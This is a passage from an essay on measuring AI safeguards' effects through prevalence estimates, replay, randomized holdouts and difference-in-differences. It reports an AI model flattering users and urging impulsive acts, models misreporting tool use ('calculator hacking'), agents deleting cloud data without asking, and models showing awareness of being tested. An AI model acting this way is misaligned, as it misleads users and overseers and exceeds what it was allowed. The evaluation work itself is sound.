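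The first two rows give rates among users, which the update was not meant to change. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies these rates to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. About 560,000 people a week may show signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million may show signs of suicidal thinking.

These estimates are fragile. For suicide, the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Counting users also multiplies the grader's mistakes. If someone sends 50 harmless messages a week and the grader wrongly flags one message in 10,000, that person has a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag, more than three times the 0.15% that OpenAI reports. OpenAI's method is presumably better than that. The company warns that it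 has to tolerate false positives to find enough of the real cases, and that its estimates may change materially. But the announcement gives no sensitivity, specificity or interval for its prevalence figures, so outsiders can't apply the correction.

The three measures of improvement differ partly because they have different baselines. The production figures compare the October version of GPT-5 with the August 15 version, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. Suppose that on the same conversations GPT-4o failed 20% of the time, the August GPT-5 30% and the October version 10.5%. The October version would then have 65% fewer failures than the August version and 47.5% fewer than GPT-4o, even if the graders agreed on every conversation.

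The prompts differ too. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the automated tests around cases its existing models were handling badly. This makes the old model look worse than it is in ordinary use and underrepresents any weaknesses the update introduced. The measured improvement also depends on which hard cases are chosen. In the main announcement, the failure rate on suicide and self-harm fell from 23% to 9%, a cut of 61%, while the cuts on the addendum's two other self-harm tests were 47% and 44%.

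Finally, the graders differ. OpenAI uses its written definitions of good and bad responses both to train the model and to score it automatically, so a model can raise its score by learning the definitions' quirks. Clinicians are a more independent check, but they agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of responses. If their mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time. Errors at that rate make a real improvement look smaller. If undesired responses fell from 40% to 10%, a cut of 75%, clinicians who are right 85% of the time would report a fall from 43% to 22%, a cut of only 49%.

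The new model did better on all three measures, and the clinicians' ratings don't depend on who was using ChatGPT that month, so the model probably did improve. It is much less clear how much of the 65% to 80% fall in production came from the new model, because OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks, and the mix of people in distress may have changed. Misbehavior rates also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category they tracked, the rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that. The production figure also measures compliance with OpenAI's definitions, not whether fewer people came to harm.

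### OpenAI's measurements in 2026

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users but gave no new prevalence figures. If 0.15% of them still showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

In May, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short notes about worrying things a user had said in earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports results from tests on hard cases. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% and 52% respectively. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting scores. A 50% improvement could mean going from 40% safe to 60%, which cuts failures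 by a third, or from 60% to 90%, which cuts them by three quarters.

*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reports that the share of health answers in production with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant during that time. If the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the true fall was at least 71%, because false flags make the measured fall an underestimate. If the monitor misses a larger share of the new model's mistakes, the true fall was less than 71%. OpenAI did not publish the human labels needed to tell which happened.

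OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports a figure closer to a prevalence of harm, the share of all the model's responses that break the mental-health rules. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it answer stored conversations and forecast a share of 0.02%, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The company cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for such rare behavior. It also used a loose significance test, which allowed a one in ten chance of a false alarm for each category and did not adjust for testing several. OpenAI could not fairly check the GPT-5.5 report's forecasts against what happened, because it had changed its method since that report.

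In August, OpenAI's hard tests and live traffic gave different results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9.9% of the simulated self-harm conversations, three times the 3.3% rate of the June model it replaced, and the difference was statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in undesired self-harm responses in its online experiments and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The simulated users may push the model in ways that real users rarely do. The experiments may also have been too small to detect the change, since even a tripling is easy to miss when failures are rare enough. OpenAI reported neither the experiments' size nor an uncertainty interval.

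## Separate the safeguard from changes in the model and its users

A good prevalence estimate can show that harm became rarer without showing why. The safeguard may have worked, the model may have improved, or people may have started asking for different things. The two main tools for separating these causes are standardization, which reweights the results to a fixed traffic mix, and replay, which runs different models and safeguards on the same stored conversations.

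### Hold the traffic mix fixed

Suppose 1% of requests are risky and the rest are everyday ones. The model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests and 0.01% of everyday requests. A year later, a safeguard has halved the rate for risky requests, but those requests now make up 5% of traffic.

| | Before | After | After, at the old traffic mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky share of requests | 1% | 5% | 1% |
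| Failure rate, risky requests | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Failure rate, everyday requests | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Failures per 100,000 requests | 29.9 | 59.5 | 19.9 |

The raw rate doubled, although the product got better at handling risky requests and no worse at handling everyday ones. To standardize the rate, the analyst multiplies each category's new failure rate by its old share of traffic and adds the results (99% × 0.01% + 1% × 1% = 0.0199%). This standardized rate is a third lower than the old rate.

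The analyst could also use the new mix. Without the safeguard, this year's traffic would have produced 109.5 failures per 100,000, so the safeguard prevented 50 per 100,000, compared with 10 at the old mix. The new mix is right for estimating how much harm the safeguard prevents now. A fixed mix is better for a chart that covers many months, because changes in the traffic mix then don't affect the line.

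Demographers have a standard compromise. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, describe a method that Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 for splitting the difference between two rates:

change in overall rate = sum of (change in share × average failure rate) + sum of (change in failure rate × average share)

In the example, the changing mix of requests added 59.6 failures per 100,000 and the lower failure rate removed 30, for an actual rise of 29.6. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses the same method to separate changes in mothers' ages and in multiple births from changes in risk within each group. The calculation requires only each category's share and rate, so a company could publish the inputs without releasing any conversations. But the 30 was calculated for a product where 3% of requests are risky, which matches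 neither year's traffic.

Standardization depends on requests in the same category being alike in both periods. Suppose half of last year's risky requests were skilled attacks that succeeded 3.5% of the time, and half were crude ones that succeeded 0.5% of the time. If many newcomers make crude attempts and the skilled share falls to a sixth, the failure rate on risky requests drops from 2% to 1% even without a safeguard. Narrower categories help, but each contains fewer failures, so its failure rate is less certain.

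The grader should also sort requests without seeing the answers. Otherwise a polite refusal might make a request look harmless, and a safeguard that refuses more would appear to change the mix of requests.

Standardizing to the old traffic mix ignores new uses, because their share of the old traffic is zero. Suppose the company adds image uploads during the year, and they make up 2% of requests and fail 3% of the time. They add 60 failures per 100,000 requests, more than everything else in the example combined. The standardized rate includes none of these failures, so the analyst has to report them separately.

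Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, find comparable cases by training a classifier to predict whether each case comes from the old data or the new. They give the most weight to cases the classifier can't confidently assign to either. On those shared cases, any difference in error must come from something other than a change in the mix they measured. In one example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Their method separates errors on kinds of people common in both states from errors on kinds rare in one of them. It can't compare errors on kinds of people found only in Maryland, because the West Virginia data doesn't include them.

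### Replay the same conversations

With standardization, anything that lowered the failure rate within a category is counted as an effect of the safeguard, including a better model. Suppose a new model launched alongside the safeguard and would have cut failures on risky requests from 2% to 1.25% by itself. The company can separate the two effects by replaying conversations from both periods through each version of the system. The table gives failures per 100,000 requests.

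| | Old traffic | New traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no safeguard | 29.9 | 109.5 |
| New model, no safeguard | 22.4 | 72.0 |
| New model with safeguard | 19.9 | 59.5 |

Only the 29.9 and the 59.5 come from live traffic. The company has to replay conversations to get the other four numbers, so it must keep the old model and a sample of old conversations. The requests are the same within each column. On the new traffic, the better model prevented 37.5 failures per 100,000 and the safeguard prevented another 12.5, a quarter of the 50 estimated using standardization.

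Those 12.5 failures are the safeguard's direct effect, meaning its effect on the answers to a given set of requests. If the safeguard is a classifier that reads only requests, the company can measure this effect by running the classifier on stored requests and checking which failures it would have blocked. If the safeguard changes what the model writes, the company has to generate new answers with the safeguard on and off. It should generate several answers to each request in both conditions, because a model can answer the same request safely once and harmfully the next time.

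The direct effect can depend heavily on the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when an AI agent should get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested four models in simulated workplaces, with and without the policy, and measured how often they caused unintended harm, such as leaking data. The table shows results for two of the four.

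| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy cut the rate of bad outcomes by 10.8 percentage points on Sol, the older model, and by 0.4 on Astra, the newer one. The 0.4 may be noise, since Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy than without it. If a company moved from Sol without the policy to Astra with it, the rate would fall by 15.8 points. An analyst would attribute 10.8 of those points to the policy if they counted it first, but only 0.4 if they counted the model change first.

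*Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values for a similar problem, in which several shifts in the data jointly change a model's performance. Shapley values average each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. Here they would credit 5.6 points to the policy and 10.2 to the model. This divides the credit consistently, but it would mislead someone deciding whether to keep the policy on Astra, where the policy contributes about 0.4 points.

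### How well replay predicts live traffic

OpenAI has tested replay under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues used 1.3 million conversations from the deployments of four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. To forecast how a new model would behave, they cut off each of its predecessor's conversations after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders then checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behavior, such as harassment and lying about tools. After launch, the researchers compared the results with live traffic.

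For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, then improved the method and filed new forecasts in April. The model was already in use by then, but they froze the new forecasts before looking at the live results, so they could not have fitted them to the outcomes.

Across three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately hard prompts, predicted 7 (54%). Three of the usual tests' six misses were on extremism. No model failed any of the extremism tests, so the scores showed no change.

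Replay did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the actual rate on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but it was not significantly more accurate overall (p = 0.66). Many of the rates had barely changed, so assuming no change was already close. Where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, replay was closer in 8 of 11 cases. It is therefore more useful for checking a safeguard that should have a large effect than for detecting a small one.

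The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer forecast, too low by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations. Because the requests were the same, any gap between the replayed and live rates had to come from flaws in the simulation. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

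An analyst should therefore avoid comparing a replayed rate with a live one. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, which is as large as the effect of a safeguard that cuts harm by a third. If the analyst replays both versions in the same simulation, flaws that affect both equally cancel out.

OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. A monitor flagged 73 of Sol's attempts and 34 of Astra's for serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without asking. That is a 53% reduction, but with so few flags, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%.

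Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This awareness might have made Astra behave better than it would in real use. But when OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed it, the reduction was 57%. Awareness stated in the reasoning therefore doesn't explain the difference, though unstated awareness might.

The live data from Deployment Simulation also make simple before-and-after claims harder to believe, since the typical behavior's rate moved more under a single model than from one model to the next. (The largest changes did come between models.)

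Suppose a harm's weekly rate moves between 8 and 13 per 100,000 when the company launches nothing. A fall from 12 to 9 after a safeguard launches could then be ordinary variation, even if each week's sample is large enough to measure the rate almost exactly. A confidence interval that reflects only sampling error would make the fall look like convincing evidence that the safeguard worked. The analyst has to compare the fall with the changes in ordinary weeks, and keep a log of every change to the model's instructions, since those can also move the rate.

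### Isolate a change in training

A company can turn off a classifier for a replay, but it can't remove safety training from a finished model. To isolate the effect of a change in training, it has to train two models that differ only in that change.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes such an experiment at OpenAI. The company had trained its models to judge the user's intent and either help fully or refuse. With safe-completion training, it instead rewarded answers that were as helpful as possible within the safety rules, such as general advice without dangerous details.

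The researchers compared two pairs of models on the same prompts, about 9,000 in the main test. They trained one pair to differ only in the type of safety training. The other pair was two released models, o3 with the old training and GPT-5 Thinking with the new.

| | Controlled pair | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Safety training | Safety training, architecture, training data and overall ability |
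| Safe answers to malicious prompts | About the same | Up 10 percentage points |
| Safe answers to 620 biology prompts | About the same | Substantially up |
| Answers that human reviewers rated clearly unsafe | Down 33% | Down 50% |

Changes in traffic can't explain either set of results, because both models in each pair answered the same prompts. But only the controlled pair isolates the training change, and it shows no such gain as the 10-point one the released models show on malicious prompts. Someone who saw only the released models would probably credit that gain to safe-completion training.

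In the controlled pair, the new training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent was unclear, and made the remaining unsafe answers less harmful.

Subtracting one column from the other also doesn't show that training caused 33 points of the 50% fall and the better model caused the other 17. The controlled models resembled o4-mini, a smaller model, and the same training might do more for a stronger one. Yuan and colleagues favor this explanation for GPT-5's larger gains. The other differences between o3 and GPT-5 would explain the gains equally well, and only a controlled pair as capable as GPT-5 could show which explanation is right.

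### What replay leaves out

Stored conversations contain only what people asked of the old product. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, people will make requests that aren't in the sample. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show how well replay would work after a sudden jump in what a model can do. Using the most recent conversations helps with gradual changes in traffic, but not with a feature that nobody has used yet.

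Very rare failures are also likely to be missing from replays. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Stored attacks can make a new safeguard look better than it is, because they were written to beat the old one. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra include a fixed set of attacks that other AI models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. Astra refused more of them than its predecessors did, but OpenAI says the older models' lower scores are expected, given how it chose the attacks. A fair comparison would also need new attacks aimed at Astra, developed with as much time and effort as the old ones.

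Agents are hard to replay because their actions depend on files, websites and other software that may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model imitate the tools. At first, a judge comparing real and simulated runs mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, about chance, after they gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. In the later Astra replay it was 42.6%, so the judge could still sometimes tell them apart.

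The largest gap is in how people react. Deployment Simulation generates only one reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts of how often a model misbehaves. But someone evaluating a block also needs to know whether the user then rewords the request or gives up. A company can have another model play the user and continue the conversation, but the result then depends on how realistically that model behaves. Replay can't measure the main effect of a ban, a warning or an age limit, because these safeguards work by changing who uses the product and what they do next.

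## Randomize what can be randomized

Replay misses how people react to a safeguard, and a before-and-after comparison of live traffic mixes the safeguard's effect with everything else that changed. A randomized test avoids both problems. The company randomly splits its users into two groups, gives the safeguard to one, and compares them over the same weeks. The same growth, news and model updates affect both groups. Apart from the safeguard, the groups differ only by chance, and the company can use a confidence interval to estimate how much difference chance could make.

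Suppose the invented product with 400 million conversations a week had left a random 1% of its users, called a holdout, without the safeguard. The holdout would have about 4 million conversations a week, including 480 harmful attempts. If 240 of those succeeded, about 24,000 attempts, give or take 3,000, would have succeeded across the whole product without the safeguard. If a new model had meanwhile cut the pass-through rate to 35% by itself, about 168 attempts in the holdout would have succeeded, which scales up to 16,800. The company can't distinguish these two cases from its totals, but it probably could from one week of holdout data.

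### Choose what to randomize

| Design | What differs | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Nothing users can see: the classifier runs but doesn't block | How often it would block, and how often wrongly | No evidence on how people react |
| Small holdout | A random few users go without the safeguard | Its full effect, including on the number of attempts | Leaves some people unprotected |
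| Current against stricter | How strict the safeguard is | The effect of the extra strictness | No evidence on what the current version achieves |
| Different warning texts | The wording | Which text works better | No evidence on whether any warning beats none |
| Time-slot switching | The hours or days when the safeguard is on | Quick effects, when users can't be kept apart | Effects that outlast the slot |
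| Stepped wedge | The date on which each group gets the safeguard | Its full effect, with everyone covered in the end | Often too few groups |

Shadow mode doesn't randomize anything, but it is good preparation for a randomized test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic classifier run in shadow mode flagged 0.05% of live traffic, and compares this with the 0.38% reported in 2025 for an earlier version. A change in traffic probably doesn't explain a gap that large, but running both versions on the same conversations would have settled the question. A low flag rate also doesn't show how much harm a classifier misses.

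Shadow mode, in which a classifier records what it would have blocked without blocking it, is more informative inside a randomized test. The company runs the classifier on everyone but lets it block requests in only one randomly assigned group. The analyst can then compare what flagged users in each group do next, such as rewording the request, giving up or coming back a week later.

For the most serious harms, companies can compare current protection with a stricter version, so that nobody gets less protection than before. They can also test several new safeguards against one control group. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook plan, proposed a month-long test of three measures against inflammatory content on 3% of users, with another 1% as the control. The test would cover most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States.

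With time-slot switching, the whole product switches between versions in random order, by the hour or the day. The sample size is then the number of slots, however many conversations each contains. Suppose the daily rate of some harm averages 10 per 100,000, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Detecting a fall from 10 to 9 would take about 35 days of each version, even if sampling error within each day were negligible.

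A **stepped-wedge design** turns an ordinary gradual launch into an experiment. The company draws lots for the order in which countries or workplaces receive the safeguard, and each week the analyst compares those that have it with those still waiting. Because coverage grows as time passes, the analysis has to adjust for the calendar week. Four countries that switch one at a time can do so in only 24 orders. A test that compares the real order with every possible one therefore can't give a p-value below 1 in 24, or about 4%. (Many companies choose the order for convenience, which makes the launch staggered but not randomized.)

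### How many conversations it takes

For a rare harm and two groups of equal size, the usual formula is:

conversations per group = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the rate without the safeguard and p₂ is the rate with it. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)². The 1.960 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.842 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size.

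For a fall from 5 to 4 per 100,000, the rates sum to 0.00009 and differ by 0.00001, so each group needs about 7.1 million conversations. The table shows how that number changes with the size of the effect and the quality of the data.

| Fall to detect, per 100,000 | Measurement | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 2.5 | Perfect labels | 0.9 million |
| 5 to 4 | Perfect labels | 7.1 million |
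| 0.5 to 0.4 | Perfect labels | 71 million |
| 5 to 4 | Perfect labels, 20 conversations from each user | 13.8 million |
| 5 to 4 | Unchecked flags from a grader with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity | 1.2 billion |
| 5 to 4 | The same grader, with people checking every flag | 8.8 million |

The fourth row is larger because conversations from one user aren't independent. Companies usually assign all of a user's conversations to the same group, and someone who misuses the product once is likely to do it again. The analyst multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of conversations per user and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike one user's conversations are. Suppose one user in 1,000 causes all the harm, in 5% of their conversations. That produces the rate of 5 per 100,000, and ρ is about 0.05. With 20 conversations per user, the multiplier is 1.95,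 so each group needs 13.8 million conversations from about 690,000 users. An analyst who ignores the correlation will report an interval that is too narrow and find effects that aren't there.

The last two rows differ because, at this prevalence, false flags outnumber correct ones by more than a hundred to one. Checking every flag would mean reading about 44,000 conversations in each group, which is a lot of work but far more practical than collecting another billion conversations.

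When the groups are unequal, the smaller one needs fewer people than it would in an even split. If everyone else has the safeguard, a 1% holdout needs about 4 million conversations with perfect labels, or 7.7 million after correcting for repeated use. The invented product would collect those in about two weeks.

OpenAI found in simulations that bad self-harm responses rose with GPT-5.6 Sol. If such responses had tripled from 1 to 3 per 100,000 conversations, then by the same formula, OpenAI's online experiments in August would each have needed about 785,000 conversations per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

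Questions about behavior after a block can be answered with much smaller samples, because the outcome is common. (For common outcomes, each rate p in the formula's sum becomes p(1 − p).) If half of silently flagged users try again and a visible block would reduce that to 40%, 385 flagged users in each group are enough to detect the difference. If 0.05% of conversations are flagged, each from a different person, that requires fewer than a million conversations per group.

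### Warnings on a dark-web search engine

*Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026) tested different warning texts on Ahmia, a search engine for the Tor network, often called the dark web. Ahmia blocks searches containing any of 1,281 terms associated with child sexual abuse material and shows a warning with a link to an anonymous self-help program. For 70 days from September 1, 2025, Ahmia rotated through one neutral message and eight persuasive ones. Each persuasive message stressed the law, the harm to children, the searcher's ability to change or the searcher's distress, and each of these themes had a negative and a positive version.

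The rotation followed a fixed ten-day order, so that every message appeared once on each day of the week. Every tenth day, Ahmia instead chose a message at random for each warning. Those seven days are the randomized experiment, with 162,873 warnings. Users clicked through to sources of help on 12.17% of warnings with the neutral message, and all eight persuasive messages drew clicks more often. The most effective, a negative message about harm to children, raised the odds of a click by 76%, which would mean clicks on about 20% of warnings.

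The random days also help explain a before-and-after result. Clicks rose from 8.73% of warnings in the 70 days before the campaign to 15.67% during it, but Ahmia had also redesigned the warning page at launch, putting the self-help program first. On the random days, even the neutral message had a click rate 3.4 percentage points higher than the old page's, about half the total rise of 6.9 points. Ó Ciardha and colleagues treat this gap as a tentative estimate of the redesign's contribution. It is tentative because the neutral message and the old page ran at different times and had different texts.

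They found no clear change in the share of searches that triggered a warning, about 15.8% both before and during the campaign. The number of warnings rose by 15%, but so did the number of searches. The estimated change in the odds of a warning at launch ranged from a 25% fall to a 13% rise, so the new messages may have deterred some people or none.

The experiment couldn't settle this, because a message appears only after someone has made a banned search. Any effect on searching would show up in later searches, which Ahmia can't link to earlier ones because it protects its users' anonymity. On days when messages were shown at random, the same person could see several. On the other days, someone put off by Monday's message might stay away on Tuesday, and their absence would be attributed to Tuesday's message. The experiment also can't show how warnings compare with no warning, since every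 banned search triggered one.

Even so, randomizing the text made the wording's effect on clicks much easier to isolate than in a regional launch like Google's. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) had to compare countries to study that launch.

### Chatbot conversations with toxic commenters

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) followed users long enough to see whether their behavior changed. They worked with moderators of seven large Reddit communities. When moderators removed a comment that an automated tool also rated as toxic, the researchers invited its writer to talk to a chatbot about their behavior online. Of about 7,400 people invited, 893 agreed. The researchers then randomly assigned these 893 to one of several chatbots or to a control group that had no conversation.

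The study randomized people only after they had agreed to discuss their behavior. People who agree probably differ from people who ignore the invitation, and in a comparison between those two groups, that difference would have looked like an effect of the chatbot. The drawback is that the results apply only to the 12% who agree.

In the second wave, which used a more casual chatbot, users showed some reflection in 34% of conversations. But over the four weeks after the removed comment, Foote and colleagues found no statistically significant difference from the control group in how toxic people's comments were, how often moderators removed another of their comments, or how much they posted.

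The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. In the first wave, about 70% of the control group had another comment removed, and the interval for the chatbots' effect ran from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 8. In the second wave, it ran from a fall of 8 to a rise of 9. The first wave had 80% power only to detect a change of about 15 points or more. On this evidence, a company could reasonably decide not to pay for these chatbots, but it couldn't conclude that they have no effect.

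Judging the chatbot by its transcripts would have made it look more effective. People who had been more toxic before the trial had more hostile conversations, so those who reflected politely may have been the least likely to offend again anyway. Crediting the chatbot with their later good behavior would have lost the benefit of random assignment.

### A good experiment with the wrong outcome

Random assignment guarantees a fair comparison only on the outcomes a company measures. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

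OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the update before launch. It ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group and the old version to another, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. The people who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, but none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users.

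A flattering model can score well on all of those measures. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, so OpenAI was partly judging the model by thumbs-up ratings, which it had trained the model to get. A larger A/B test would have made the company more confident in the wrong decision. A longer test might have helped, since OpenAI admitted in its first account that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

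By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem in early use. It changed the model's instructions that night and began fully rolling back to the older version the next day. It has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch when experts have doubts or imperfect measures point to a problem, even if A/B results look good. Teams testing a safeguard can do the equivalent by naming the harm as the main outcome before the test starts and having people read a sample of conversations from both groups, including ones that no grader flagged.

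### When the groups affect each other

A randomized test assumes that assigning a user to one group doesn't change what happens to users in the other group. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, and attackers cause it deliberately.

An attacker with several accounts can look for one without the safeguard. With a 1% holdout, someone with 10 accounts has about a 10% chance of having at least one in the holdout, and someone with 100 accounts has about a 63% chance. Because the holdout is small, a few of these attackers can badly distort the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful attempts a week, 10 of them in the holdout, and attackers move 2% of the rest to holdout accounts. Attempts in the holdout triple to about 30, which makes the safeguard look far more effective than it is.

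Methods also spread between groups. Someone in the unprotected group may use their access to work out a prompt that also succeeds against the safeguard, and post it where everyone can copy it. Harm then rises in the protected group, and the safeguard looks worse than it would if everyone had it. A ban that removes the people who write and share such prompts can also reduce harm in the unprotected group, and the comparison misses that part of the benefit. Facebook's planned test had a similar problem because two of its measures limited resharing, and a post that a treated user doesn't reshare also doesn't reach people in the control group.

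The usual remedy is to randomize larger units. A company can put accounts that share a device, a payment method or an employer in the same group, which makes it harder for attackers to switch to a less protected account. If attack methods spread too widely for that, it can randomize whole countries or time slots, though this shrinks the effective sample from millions of users to a few dozen units. Keeping the groups secret and the test short gives attackers less time to find the less protected group. None of these designs detects an attacker who leaves for another company's model, so the departure is counted as a success.

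Long holdouts have a different problem when the safeguard is part of a model's training, because people without it have to stay on the old model. After six months, the holdout compares a new model with the safeguard to an outdated one without it, so it no longer isolates the safeguard's effect. If the safeguard is a separate classifier, a company can avoid this by giving both groups all other updates. With safety training, it would have to keep producing a version of each new model without that training, so it usually makes more sense to end the holdout when the next model arrives.

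### Withholding protection

A company that runs a holdout leaves some people without a measure it expects to protect them, usually without telling them. The main example has become TikTok, and *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account of a confidential company review. In 2021, TikTok changed its recommendations to stop flooding people with harmful content, but kept 10% of its US users, about 15 million people, on the old version for up to a year. One of them was a 16-year-old who saw a stream of videos about suicide and depression and died by suicide in February 2022. We can't tell from his case whether the change would have saved him, but TikTok acknowledged in its review that its protections did not reach him "by design".

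In August 2026, two US senators asked TikTok why it had included minors in such control groups, according to *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026). New York's attorney general then added the test to a lawsuit. *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (Carville and Mekelburg, 2026) reports that TikTok denies making the platform less safe for the people in its tests and says it tests features to learn how they work in the real world.

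That defense has some force when nobody knows whether a safeguard works. The safeguard may do nothing, or block people who need help, and a company that gives it to everyone at once may never find out. Staged launches also withhold protection, though nobody calls them experiments. Suppose a safeguard would cut harmful conversations on the invented product from 5 to 4 per 100,000. A launch that adds a quarter of users each week would allow 6,000 harmful conversations that an immediate launch would have prevented. A two-week holdout of 1% would allow 80. If the company has to launch in stages anyway, choosing the order by lottery adds no delay and produces evidence that a convenient order wouldn't.

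This reply doesn't justify what TikTok did. The company wanted to know whether the safer feed reduced "stickiness", a measure of engagement, so it left users at risk to answer a business question. It also left 15 million people unprotected, when a group of about 390,000 would have been enough to detect a fall from 50 to 40 harmed users per 100,000. Shopifreaks' *TikTok kept 10% of US users out* (2026) reports that TikTok's own review recommended shrinking such groups to below 1% of users.

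New York also alleges that when thousands of people tried to switch on safety tools, TikTok gave them versions that didn't work. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), one of these tools was meant to reset a user's recommendations. A placebo helps researchers separate the effect of a tool from the effect of deciding to use it, but these people had asked for protection, and someone who believes they have it may stop looking for other ways to get it.

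A defensible holdout therefore starts from real doubt about whether the safeguard helps, and it measures the harm itself. The company uses the formula to set the size of the holdout, fixes an end date, and has someone outside the product team check the results early and stop the test if the unprotected group is clearly worse off. The company leaves out children and people who have asked for the safeguard. Where a single successful attack could kill many people, it shouldn't leave anyone unprotected to improve an estimate, but it can compare the current protection with a stricter version.

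## Compare groups that got the safeguard with groups that did not

Companies often launch a safeguard in some countries before others, without choosing the countries at random. An analyst can still use the countries that did not get it to estimate what would have happened in the launch countries without the safeguard. The standard method, difference-in-differences, compares the change over time in the group that got the safeguard (the launch group) with the change in a group that did not (the comparison group). The method dates from the 1840s and is now the most common way to estimate causal effects in the social sciences, according to *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025).

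Suppose a company launches a filter in some countries, and graders measure harmful conversations per 100,000 in all of them.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch countries | 12 | 9 | −3 |
| Comparison countries | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Gap | 2 | −2 | −4 |

The estimate is the number in the bottom right corner:

effect = (launch group after − launch group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

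If the rate in the launch countries had changed as it did in the other countries, it would have risen from 12 to 13 harmful conversations per 100,000. It fell to 9 instead, so the filter prevented 4 harmful conversations per 100,000. The groups don't have to start at the same rate, because any constant difference between them cancels out.

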